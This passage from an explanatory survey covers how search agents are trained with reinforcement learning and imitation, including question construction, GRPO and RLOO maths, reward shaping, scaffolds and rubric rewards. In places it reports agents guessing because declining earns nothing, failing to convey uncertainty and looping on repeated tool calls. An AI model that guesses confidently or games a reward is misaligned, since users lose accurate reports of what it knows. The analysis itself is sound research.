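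The table lists what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have disclosed about each version. In the last column, "inferred" means that reinforcement learning on reports is a reasonable guess, but the company's account of that version doesn't confirm it.

| Maker | Date | Base model | Training disclosed | Kind of reward disclosed | Reinforcement learning on reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2025 | Early version of o3 | Reinforcement learning on browsing and reasoning tasks, plus safety training | Judge model compares the response with a known answer or a rubric | Documented, but not how many tasks required full reports |
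| OpenAI, as reported by The Decoder | February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | None with the update | None with the update | Inferred from the 2025 version |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | "The latest models", unnamed | None on the help page | None on the help page | Inferred from the 2025 version |
| Haas and Basu Mallick, for Google | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Reinforcement learning for search; training for report quality by an unstated method | None | Inferred |
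| Haas and Tadepalli, for Google | April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | "Teaching" the agent to weigh conflicting evidence, by an unstated method | None | Inferred |
| Anthropic | June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, in its tests | Prompts, tools and division of labour, with no account of training | None; a rubric and judge model for testing | Not documented |

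## How does a question with a checkable answer train an agent to search?

Several research groups have published their methods for training search agents in far more detail than OpenAI or Google have. Most of these methods depend on short questions with one known answer, and a training run needs thousands of them. A good question is hard to answer, but its answer is quick to check. The usual way to create one is to start from the answer.

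### Building a question backwards

The best-known questions of this kind are in BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 that Wei, Fulford and colleagues published in 2025. The writer picks a fact first, then writes a question that leads to it only through several indirect clues. For the Chinese version, described in *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), each writer chose an objective and specific fact, such as a name, date or title, and usually combined at least two kinds of condition in the question, such as a period and a place. The writer then tried three sets of keywords in each of three search engines. If the answer appeared on the first page of results, the writer had to make the question harder.

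*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which applies a similar method to recent facts, includes a worked example. The question writer received a database entry for *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in Britain in March 2026. The writer then found the website of one of the film's production companies, whose name comes from zero-based budgeting, a method in which every budget starts from nothing. Another page covered the second company, the film's theme of diaspora, and the artist who directed it and played the lead. The finished question asks for the film's title and gives these details without the names. It describes one company as named after a strict financial planning method from the 1970s and the other as having a five-letter name.

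An agent has to work in the opposite direction, from the clues to the title. It might identify the budgeting method, guess the company's name, look for the company's films and test each one against the other clues. Someone who already has the title can confirm it by opening two or three pages. Checking is even simpler during training, because the program already has the correct answer stored and only compares two short pieces of text.

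Several weak clues can together make a hard question. Suppose a catalogue lists 125,000 short films and each of three unrelated clues fits one film in 50. One clue leaves 2,500 candidates, two leave 50, and all three leave one. No single search finds that film, but checking a proposed title takes three look-ups, regardless of the catalogue's size.

*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark, distinguishes two ways to arrange clues. In a "parallel-branching" question, like the catalogue example, independent conditions all describe the answer. In a "multi-hop" question, like the one about the budgeting method and the company, the agent must find one fact before it can look for the next. Each question in the benchmark needs at least four steps or conditions.

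Writing a question backwards from its answer guarantees that the answer fits the clues, but other answers may fit them too. To find these, Zhou and colleagues ran several AI systems on their 404 hardest candidate questions and had people check whether any different answers the systems gave also met every condition. They rejected 115 questions, more than a quarter, as ambiguous.

### Producing questions by the thousand

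Writing and checking questions by hand is too slow for training, so developers have language models do most of the work. In *SearchArt* (2026), a team at Huawei Cloud starts from obscure Wikipedia entries, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. A program searches the web for facts about each entry and links them into a large graph of people, places or organisations and the relations between them. It then selects parts of the graph with long chains, many branches, and evidence scattered over many sources. A language model turns each part into a question, replacing names, dates and numbers with indirect descriptions.

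The team's measure of scattered evidence, as printed, rises as the evidence becomes more concentrated, which is the opposite of what the team says it wants. The measure divides the standard deviation of the number of facts per source by the mean. Eight facts spread evenly over four sources give 0, while five from one source and one from each of the others give 0.87. Either the program selects for low values or the formula contains a mistake.

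Three rounds of attempts then filter the questions:

1. A baseline model tries each question several times without tools. The team keeps the question only if every attempt fails, since a correct answer would mean that the model might not need to search.
2. The same model tries again with search tools. The team gives priority to questions that it gets right in at most half of its attempts.
3. A stronger agent tries those. If it never reaches the recorded answer, the team discards the question, because nobody can tell whether it is very hard or simply wrong.

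The last round also limits the training questions to those the strongest available agent can answer. One match with the recorded answer proves that an agent can reach that answer, but it doesn't rule out other correct answers. An ambiguous question of the kind that Zhou and colleagues rejected could therefore pass all three rounds, although Huawei's team instructs its question-writing model to keep answers unique.

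Successful attempts can also serve as training examples. Huawei's team first trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, to imitate trajectories from larger models, and then used reinforcement learning with eight attempts per question and up to 100 tool calls per attempt. The model's score on BrowseComp rose from 61.0 to 70.06. The team doesn't separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning. Differences in testing may also explain some of the gain, because the earlier score comes from the model's official report and the later one from the team's own test.

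Tongyi DeepResearch, which Alibaba also trained on questions with known answers, scored 43.4 in *SearchArt*'s comparison. This is weak evidence about which training method is better, because Huawei's team started from a model that already scored well above 43.4.

### One training step

Suppose developers train a model on the film question. They run it several times from the same starting point, and the attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random. In one attempt, the model looks up the budgeting method and reaches the right title. In the others, it searches for films about diaspora and settles on wrong titles.

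In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent this way on the live web, using 256 questions per training step and 16 attempts at each. Each step therefore involved 4,096 attempts, with up to ten tool calls per attempt, before the model changed. They needed 50 servers to handle the searches and page requests.

A program then scores each final answer. Zheng and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the known answer) with recall (the share of the known answer's words that appear in the answer):

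$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Counting matching words is an easy but crude way to score an answer. If the known answer is "14 April 1998", the wrong answer "15 April 1998" scores 0.67, because two of its three words match. The correct answer "The film is Where do I go from Here?" scores only 0.8, because three of its nine words aren't in the known answer.

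In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the F1 score with a judge model, and their agent improved substantially. The judge can be a cheap model, since theirs agreed with a more expensive one in 97.62% of cases.

The next step is to turn scores into changes to the model. Zheng and colleagues used a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, its advantage is

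$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Say that four attempts at the film question earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433$$

The successful attempt gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failed one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training then makes the words in the successful attempt more likely, including its search queries, and the words in the others less likely. The push depends on how the rest of the group did:

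| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

A rare success affects training more than a common one. If all attempts succeed or all fail, their rewards are equal and no attempt is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

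Question difficulty therefore matters. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success only about 15% of the time. If the chance is 10%, this rises to 81%. Wan and colleagues ran 256 attempts at each candidate question. From their harder source, they kept only questions the model answered correctly between 2.5% and 10% of the time. For the easier source, they set the upper limit at 50%.

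Most versions of the method also limit how far one batch of attempts can move the model. For each word, the program calculates $r$, the word's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. In *SearchArt*, the training objective for each word is

$$\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\ 0.8,\ 1.28)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

where clip replaces values of $r$ outside the range with the nearest limit. A word from a successful attempt earns nothing more once it is 1.28 times as likely as before, and a word from a failed attempt gets no further push once its probability has fallen to 0.8 of the original.

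This limit matters because developers often update the model several times on the same attempts, and those attempts go out of date as the model changes. Wan and colleagues switched to a related method, RLOO, which collects fresh attempts for every update, and their agent reached higher scores. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1 and −0.33. Wan and colleagues credit the fresh attempts for the improvement. The new formula doesn't seem to have caused it, since GRPO's scores hardly changed when they removed its division by the standard deviation and an adjustment for length.

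### Why the update skips the web pages

Some of the text in a trajectory comes from the search engine and the web pages, not from the model. Zheng and colleagues mask that text so the update ignores it.

Without the mask, training on a successful attempt would also make the model more likely to write the text of the pages it had read, including advertisements. The model might start to make up search results instead of waiting for real ones. Training on a failed attempt would make the model less likely to write the text of the pages it had read, even if those pages were accurate.

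Masked text still affects what the model does next. If a page names the production company, the model can use that name in its next query, and the training update applies to that query. So training changes how the model responds to a page without teaching it to reproduce the page.

### One score for every step

Nobody tells the model which of its searches helped. *SFR-DeepResearch*, from the software company Salesforce, gives every step of an attempt the reward that the final answer earned. If the model wasted two searches on diaspora festivals during its successful attempt at the film question before trying the budgeting method, those two searches get the same +1.73 as the one that found the company. Working out which steps deserve credit for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

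The method works anyway because it compares many attempts. Suppose all four began with the same search. That search gets +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which adds up to zero, so training makes it neither more nor less likely. A useless detour that occurs only in the successful attempt does get reinforced, but the same kind of detour will turn up in failed attempts at other questions. Over many thousands of attempts, these accidents tend to cancel out, and training favours steps that make a correct answer more likely. Those steps can include checking an answer against a second source, even though checking itself earns no marks.

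Long attempts make this harder. An attempt with 40 steps puts 40 steps into the update, while one with five steps puts in only five, so long attempts can dominate. The Salesforce team therefore divides the advantage by the number of steps, $T_i$:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) \cdot T_i}$$

In the earlier example, each step of a five-step success would get about +0.35, and each step of a 40-step failure would get about −0.014. When the team trained the agent without this correction, it made more and more tool calls while its scores fell, and eventually repeated identical calls.

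The team says that long attempts came to dominate training even when they failed and earned negative rewards. That doesn't fully explain the repetition, since a negative advantage should make a repeated call rarer. Long attempts that succeeded may also have contributed, because every pointless repeat in them earned a positive advantage.

### Rewards for more than the final answer

Developers can also add rewards for how the agent worked. *SearchArt* combines three scores:

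$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{format}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{turn}}$$

The first reward is for the answer. The format reward is 1 if every tool call follows the required syntax and 0 otherwise. The turn reward depends on how many steps the agent took. With a maximum of 100 steps, it is highest between 20 and 70, drops to zero at 80, and is negative after that. Very short attempts also score below zero. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the format and turn rewards count.

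Huawei's team describes its two extra rewards as step-by-step feedback, but the formula for each gives one number for the whole attempt. An agent could make 30 correctly formatted but irrelevant searches and get full marks on both. The team doesn't report testing what these rewards added. Wan and colleagues tested a small reward for finishing in the right format and found it made almost no difference. Neither team's work is much evidence for or against Ought's proposal, in which a grader would judge whether each search was sensible.

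The Salesforce team gets some of the benefit of grading individual steps without grading any. It takes unfinished attempts and starts a group of new ones from the point each had reached. The attempts in a group share everything before that point, so any difference in their rewards must come from what happened afterwards.

### What the trained agents achieved

Search-R1, one of the earlier agents of this kind, learned by searching a stored copy of Wikipedia. Zheng and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent would learn better on the live web. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and collected 80,000 questions from existing sets, three-quarters of which need facts from more than one page. Without an imitation stage first, their agent's F1 score rose from 0.375 to about 0.55 during training.

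The table shows what percentage of each agent's answers a judge model accepted, first in Zheng and colleagues' tests and then in Wan and colleagues' tests. Wan and colleagues removed questions with faulty answer keys from most of the sets.

| Question set | Search-R1 (Zheng) | DeepResearcher (Zheng) | Search-R1 (Wan) | DeepResearcher (Wan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0 | 64.3 | 72.8 | 79.8 |
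| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 47.9 | 66.6 | 78.4 | 85.4 |
| Bamboogle | 57.6 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 78.3 |
| BrowseComp | not tested | not tested | 0.6 | 2.2 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that training on the live web is a "fundamental requirement" for research agents. Their agent, DeepResearcher, came out ahead in both sets of tests, but its lead on Bamboogle, which needs information from outside Wikipedia, fell from 15 points to 3 in the later set. The agents also differed in more than where they searched. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Search-R1 could search only Wikipedia, while DeepResearcher could search the whole web. A fairer comparison is with R1-Searcher, another agent trained on Wikipedia, which scored 65.6 on Bamboogle in their tests even though it could search the web.

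Both agents did poorly on BrowseComp. Wan and colleagues' best agent, also built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 71.07 over ten sets of questions but scored only 6.2 on BrowseComp. Huawei's agent scored ten times as high there, but it used a larger and much newer model, trained on harder questions and could make far more tool calls.

The Salesforce team trained three models that had already learned to reason at length, and gave them a search engine, a page reader and Python. It kept the tools basic so that the training tasks wouldn't be too easy. Its best agent, built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, scored 28.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 17.3% for the original model. It also scored 82.8% on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents.

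Some of the team's gains came without reinforcement learning. The team rearranged how earlier tool calls and results appeared in the text another model, QwQ-32B, reads, and its FRAMES score rose from 58.0 to 68.0 before any training. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 72.0. The training tasks also included mathematics, code and reports graded against rubrics, so these results don't show what training on short-answer questions alone would achieve.

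### Where the method breaks

Training on ambiguous questions can discourage good research. If two films fit the clues and an agent finds the one that isn't in the answer key, its attempt scores zero, and training discourages every step that led there. Faulty questions are common. Wan and colleagues had a strong language model review their training questions, and it judged 62% of those from one source and 39% of those from another to be low quality. Some of those judgements may be too strict, but an agent did better when trained on the remaining questions, after those that were too easy or too hard had also been removed.

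Changing pages cause a similar problem. If the answer key names last year's chief executive, a correct answer would be marked wrong, so Zheng and colleagues dropped time-sensitive questions, along with subjective ones such as which smartphone is best. Search results also vary from one hour to the next, and some requests fail. If one attempt succeeds only because its search went through and another's didn't, it gets a higher advantage by luck. Zheng and colleagues therefore retry failed requests and store search results, for example for seven days, so that identical queries get identical results.

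An agent can also give a correct answer without having found it through search. When a question has two possible answers, such as which of two films came out first, a blind guess is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever searches came before it. Questions built backwards usually have too many possible answers for blind guessing to work, but a model can still guess from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that, without any tools, one model correctly answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions at least once in four attempts.

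To reduce this, Zheng and colleagues had the untrained model answer each training question ten times without searching, and removed the question if any response contained the answer. Huawei's first round of filtering serves the same purpose. Neither filter catches a model that learns half of the answer from a page and guesses the rest.

The reward also gives the model no reason to admit that it doesn't know. Declining to answer scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average. Zheng and colleagues saw their agent decline in some cases anyway, but they point out that the usual scores give no credit for it. Huawei's team deals with the problem outside the reward. When its finished agent has a candidate answer, a separate tool rates how well the evidence supports it from 0 to 100, and the agent has to keep searching or decline to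 answer unless the rating is above 90.

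## Where does the agentic behaviour come from?

A higher score doesn't prove that an agent has become more agentic, because the agent might make the same searches as before and read the results better. To find the source of agentic behaviour, researchers need records of what agents did before and after training, and experiments that change one factor at a time. They have published some of both. The records cover how much agents search fairly well, but they have less evidence on habits such as double-checking an answer or admitting failure.

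### How searching changed during training

Zheng and colleagues gave their agent no trajectories to imitate, so changes in its behaviour during training came from reinforcement learning on short-answer questions. They grouped the questions by how many facts the agent had to find in sequence and counted its tool calls, which generally rose in every group. For questions that needed four facts, the number was still rising after 34 training steps. Since the reward depended only on the answer and its format, the model probably searched more because attempts with more searching tended to end in better answers.

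However, counting only tool calls can make an agent seem less active than it is. Wan and colleagues let their agent put several queries into one search call. When they added harder questions to its training, it made fewer search calls but sent many more queries, and its responses grew from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Shao and colleagues found that their agent favoured paper search for scientific questions and web search for general questions, health questions and simple facts, though about 45% of its calls on general topics still went to paper search. This choice of tools kept costs down, because paper search is free. A literature question cost about a fifth of a cent, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's product. Because the counts describe the finished agent, they don't show where its preferences came from. The agent had imitated trajectories that GPT-5 produced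 with the same kinds of tools, so it may have copied GPT-5's preferences before any reward shaped its own.

In *SearchArt*, the number of tool calls dropped sharply early in reinforcement learning and then levelled off, while the reward kept rising. The reward discouraged very long attempts, and Huawei's team also introduced a penalty for redundant calls after noticing that many of the attempts that ran out of space were full of repetitive searches that found little. The drop therefore shows that the model responded to its reward. It is little evidence of how much searching the questions needed, or against the idea that reinforcement learning makes agents search more.

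The team also compared the finished agent with the original model, Qwen3.5-27B, on two benchmarks:

| Turns per question | Original model | Finished agent |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, average | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| BrowseComp, median | 20 | 20 |
| BrowseComp, 90th percentile | 81.0 | 98.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH, average | 17.2 | 18.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH, 90th percentile | 39.0 | 43.5 |

The finished agent takes slightly more turns than the original model, even though reinforcement learning reduced its tool calls. The most likely explanation is that the imitation stage, which used long trajectories from larger models, had first raised the number of turns. This is an inference, because the training and test questions were different.

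Almost all the extra turns on BrowseComp are in the longest runs. Huawei's team interprets this as persistence on hard questions, but long runs often fail. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenResearcher*, analysed more than 97,000 trajectories from one model and found that successful ones averaged 38.4 tool calls, while failed ones averaged 71.7. Most of the difference came from extra searches, as the model kept rewording its query without finding a useful page. Some of the extra turns by Huawei's agent may be similar unproductive searches.

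Qwen3.5-27B already averaged 34 turns before Huawei's team trained it, and the team's training raised that average only slightly, so that training can't be the main source of the model's persistence. Alibaba had previously trained the model to follow instructions and reason, and perhaps to search.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes another agent whose reward favours short runs. If a correct attempt takes $T$ steps and earns a reward $r$, step $i$ receives

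$$r \times \gamma^{T-i}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With a $\gamma$ of 0.95, for example, the first step of a correct 10-step run would get 63% of the reward, and the first step of a correct 30-step run only 23%. Yet the finished agent averages 23 reasoning steps and visits more than 200 web addresses per task. Its long runs are clearly not the result of a bonus for length. Moonshot AI gives no matching count from before training, so it is unclear whether the agent learned to take more steps or to use them better.

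### Habits that rest on examples

There is much less evidence for changing plans, cross-checking and admitting failure. Zheng and colleagues say that all three emerged during training, but they support this with four selected runs. In one, the agent makes a plan and later merges two of its steps. In another, it finds the right answer with its first tool call, then keeps searching to confirm it. In the third, it rewrites a query after the results fail to match the question. In the fourth, it declines to give an answer because it hasn't found one.

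These runs show that the trained agent can do such things, but not how often it does them or whether the original model did them too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned from a great deal of human text, so it might occasionally reword a failed search without further training. Researchers could settle both questions by having graders count the changes of plan in a few hundred runs from before and after training, without telling them which are which.

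Moonshot AI also reports that new abilities emerged during reinforcement learning and highlights two. According to ThakiCloud's *Complete Analysis of Moonshot AI Kimi-Researcher*, the agent works through contradictions between sources and makes extra checks even when a question looks easy. Again, these descriptions include no counts. Neither does OpenAI's statement that its model learned to plan and backtrack, the most widely known claim of this kind.

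One would expect Zheng and colleagues' reward to encourage cross-checking, because an agent that checks its answer will sometimes catch a mistake. But declining to answer earns nothing, so the one example of the model admitting failure probably reflects a habit it already had, and more training might weaken that habit. OpenAI warned at launch that its own system often failed to convey uncertainty accurately.

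Of the markers of agentic behaviour, deciding when to stop seems to be the one developers are least willing to leave to the model. Anthropic watched its agents work step by step and saw some continue after they had enough information, so it wrote rules about effort. Huawei's team lets its finished agent answer only if a separate tool rates the evidence highly enough. In both systems, the agent's ability to stop at a sensible point comes partly from rules that people wrote.

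### Changing one ingredient at a time

Wan and colleagues ran the cleanest experiments on training choices. They changed one thing from each experiment to the next and usually repeated each experiment three times. The model, tools and limit on turns stayed the same during training, so the scaffold can't explain the differences in behaviour.

Harder training questions made the agent send more queries. Removing questions that were faulty, too easy or too hard made it open pages more often. This matters because a search result contains only a short excerpt, and an agent that opens the page can check whether the excerpt is misleading. Switching to a training method that collects fresh attempts for every update also led to more page reading and longer responses. Wan and colleagues suggest that this method let the model move further from its starting point in the same number of updates.

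These results are good evidence that practice on checkable questions can create agentic habits, and that the choice of questions affects which habits the model learns. However, more activity doesn't always lead to better answers. The harder questions changed the agent's behaviour a lot but made it improve only slightly faster. Every experiment used the same small model, so larger ones might respond differently.

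The rival explanations also predict different results when developers leave out a stage of training. The table shows scores for each stage. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the tests differ between rows.

| Agent and test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, four sets of long answers | 31.9 | 53.9 | 65.6 |
| Li and colleagues, BrowseComp-Plus | 20.8 | 54.8 | no such stage |
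| *SearchArt*, BrowseComp-Plus | 58.4 | not reported separately | 63.5 |
| Moonshot AI, Humanity's Last Exam | 8.6 | no separate score | 26.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues, short answers (F1 score) | 0.375 | no such stage | about 0.55 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement in Shao and colleagues' agent and all of it in Li and colleagues' agent. Zheng and colleagues improved their agent with reinforcement learning alone, and Moonshot AI credits reinforcement learning with almost all of its agent's improvement. So neither method is necessary, and either can produce a large gain.

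Shao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the original Qwen3-8B, without imitation first. Scores rose dramatically, but after the same amount of training they were still lower than if the model had first imitated just 5% of the GPT-5 trajectories, or about 800 of them. A likely reason is that a model can only reinforce behaviour that turns up in its own attempts, and one that already writes reasonable queries will produce more attempts worth reinforcing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* similarly argues that what a model learns from huge amounts of text in the earliest stage of training makes it feasible for reinforcement learning to find good behaviour at all.

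Shao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the reward matters. Qwen models sometimes improve even when their rewards are meaningless, so the team trained one version with random rewards. The versions trained against rubrics scored higher. Rewards on long answers can therefore teach a model something useful, as the second of the rival explanations requires. However, the higher scores could reflect better writing rather than better research. The team also used a small extra reward to encourage effective use of search, so any increase in searching might have come partly from that.

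### What a model learns by copying an agent

Li and colleagues' experiment is the best test of whether imitation can produce an agent, because it used only imitation. They collected about 6,000 difficult questions with known answers and made a private copy of a small part of the web, with 15 million documents, including pages with the evidence for each question. The teacher, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, could search this collection, open a document, and find an exact phrase within it. It attempted every question 16 times without seeing the answer. Many runs used more than 100 tool calls.

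The student, a smaller model from NVIDIA, learned to reproduce about 55,000 of the trajectories that ended in a correct answer. Training took eight hours on eight processors. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, the student's score rose from 20.8 to 54.8, which closed about four-fifths of the gap to the teacher's 62.2. On the original BrowseComp, which uses the live web, its score rose from 10.6 to 26.3, although the student had never trained on live searches.

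By the markers used here, the student's behaviour on BrowseComp is agentic, whatever method produced it. Each question needs its own searches, which the student couldn't have copied from the training data. It had to write queries that fitted what it had just read, so it did more than imitate the look of research.

The most surprising result was that the student did about as well copying failed runs as copying successful ones. Li and colleagues trained one version only on runs that ended in a correct answer, another only on runs that ended in a wrong one, and a third on a mixture. Their scores were 54.8, 55.1 and 54.5, too close to rank. A failed run still shows how to reword a query, when to open a page and what to do after a dead end. Reinforcement learning would instead have made the student less likely to repeat anything in the failed runs.

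This matters for hard-to-grade work, where nobody can sort correct trajectories from wrong ones. If sorting makes little difference, developers can train a model to imitate a good researcher's working methods without grading any reports. But the evidence covers only one teacher, one student and one benchmark, and all the questions had definite answers. The failed runs also came from a competent teacher and reached a conclusion, so they were not examples of bad research in general.

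The teacher's access to evidence did matter. When Li and colleagues removed the pages containing the evidence from the collection, the teacher still answered 43.8% of questions correctly, down from 56.9%. But a student trained on those runs scored 6.4, well below the untrained model's 20.8. One plausible explanation is that the teacher was relying on memory and guesses, and the smaller student learned to answer without evidence but lacked the teacher's knowledge.

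In Shao and colleagues' tests on long answers, imitation was enough for a small student model to match its teacher, GPT-5. With the same search tools, GPT-5 averaged 51.3 on the four benchmarks, slightly less than the student. But results varied by topic, and the student beat GPT-5 by 11 points on scientific literature and trailed it by 11 on general topics. Training with rewards then raised the student's average well above GPT-5's.

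All this counts heavily against the premise that imitation trains models to produce plausible text rather than pursue results, at least when the models copy trajectories. Even if imitation were the only way to train models for hard-to-grade work, those models would not have to be tool-like.

But imitation only passes on behaviour that a person or model already has. OpenAI trained both teachers, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B. It credits reinforcement learning for the habits of its deep research model, and the two teachers may well have got theirs the same way. If so, the students' agency comes indirectly from reinforcement learning. Recordings of people doing their own research would avoid this dependence, but neither research team used them.

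Part of what the students copied probably came from instructions. Li and colleagues instructed their teacher model to reason before every tool call and to finish only when it was confident. Shao and colleagues gave GPT-5 a prompt that set out how to search. The students then learned from runs that followed these instructions, so training built behaviour from the scaffold into the students themselves. This makes it hard to fully separate the effects of training from those of the scaffold.

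### How much the scaffold supplies

Delegation is the marker that depends most on the scaffold. In Anthropic's research system, subagents search in parallel, each in its own working space, and return their findings to the lead agent, which decides whether to start more subagents. On Anthropic's internal evaluation, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. This is presumably a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40, the team would have scored about 76.

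The system did best on questions that split easily into separate searches. Anthropic's example is a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms. The team of agents divided up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The lead agent didn't delegate well at first, however. It sometimes gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic changed the prompts so that the lead agent gave each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The lead agent still worked out the subtasks itself, but Anthropic had told it what a good subtask looks like.

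It is also unclear how much of the 90.2% gain came from dividing the work and how much from doing more of it. Anthropic says that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system therefore typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to spend enough tokens on the problem. A fairer test of delegation would give a single agent the same number of tokens, although it might fill its context window before it could use them all.

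Saving time is another reason to delegate. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduces Agent Swarm, which runs agents in parallel because an agent that makes its tool calls one at a time takes longer with every call. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions by running subagents and tool calls in parallel.

Simpler parts of the scaffold can also change an agent's behaviour. Li and colleagues took tools away from GPT-OSS-120B without retraining it. With all three tools, it averaged 50 calls per question and scored 62.2. With search alone, it averaged 71 calls but scored only 43.9, because it could no longer open a page to settle a question. Moonshot AI found that an agent trained with software that discards unneeded documents went through 30% more rounds of work than one trained without it. Wan and colleagues raised their agent's average score from 69.9 to 71.1 just by showing it an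 error message after a faulty tool call instead of ending the run.

The limit on tool calls matters too. OpenAI's pass rate on expert tasks rose under a higher limit, which suggests that its model sometimes used the extra calls rather than stopping early. Li and colleagues found the same pattern on BrowseComp-Plus, though the gains began to level off after about 100 turns. They also found that failed runs are longer. The two findings are compatible because hard questions lead to long runs, and although many of these fail, a higher limit lets some succeed.

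A larger token budget also can't replace a better model. Anthropic reports that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. Shao and colleagues' agent doubled its average score on long answers after training while using the same tools, which is evidence that the scaffold doesn't supply most of the agency. Scaffolds can extend, restrict and direct what a model does, but the model still has to write a sensible next query. The experiments with fixed tools show that it can learn this from rewards or from another agent's example.

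## How can a long report be turned into a reward?

Most of the reinforcement learning described so far used questions with known answers. Shao and colleagues used only open-ended questions for reinforcement learning, about 9,000 of them, so every reward depended on scoring a report. They scored each report against a rubric, and most of the difficulty is in writing good criteria.

### From criteria to a number

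Suppose the rubric for question $x$ has $K$ criteria. Each criterion $r_{x,k}$ has a weight $w_{x,k}$, and a judge model scores the report $y$ on it as 0, 0.5 or 1. The report's overall score is

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{x,k}\,\text{Judge}(r_{x,k}, y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_{x,k}>0} w_{x,k}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the weighted judge scores. The denominator is the sum of only the positive weights, which is the most a report could earn, so a perfect report scores 1 however long the rubric is.

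Take the physician's rubric again, with 3 points for the variant's effect on the protein, 2 for a study on patients' cells and −1 for an unsupported recommendation. Suppose a report gets the protein right, describes a study only vaguely, and recommends a drug without evidence. The judge scores are 1, 0.5 and 1:

$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 1}{3 + 2} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6$$

On a negative criterion, a judge score of 1 means the report has the fault. Without the unsupported recommendation, this report would have scored 0.8. A report that did nothing except recommend a drug without evidence would score −0.2.

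The judge scores the report on one criterion at a time and is instructed to ignore everything else about it. Its scores are fairly repeatable, at least on average. When Shao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge the same answers twice, the average scores on two long-answer benchmarks changed by 0.16 and 0.25 points. The judge could still be biased, because one that always gives long reports higher scores would also be repeatable.

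Training then uses these scores as it uses scores for short answers, by comparing each report with the others written for the same question. If all eight reports meet a criterion, or all eight miss it, the criterion adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect which reports training favours. So even a criterion that describes a good report perfectly is useful only if some of the model's current reports meet it and others don't.

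### Criteria that change during training

The easiest way to get a rubric is to ask a language model to write one from memory, but these tend to be vague. Shao and colleagues distinguish criteria that require specific content ("mention benchmarks A and B") from those that only name a topic ("discuss benchmarks"). A report can satisfy the second kind by mentioning the topic in passing or by making something up. When a model wrote criteria from memory, only 22% were specific, compared with 56% when it wrote them after a search.

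The team's method, reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics, starts with a search and then keeps revising the criteria:

1. *Search before writing criteria.* A program searches for the question and gives the top results to a language model, which writes the initial criteria using only those results. These criteria stay in place throughout training.
2. *Sample several reports.* The agent researches the question eight times and writes eight reports.
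3. *Compare the reports.* GPT-4.1 receives all eight, the search results behind them and the existing criteria. It writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths or findings that the existing criteria miss, and negative ones describe faults. It can also write none.
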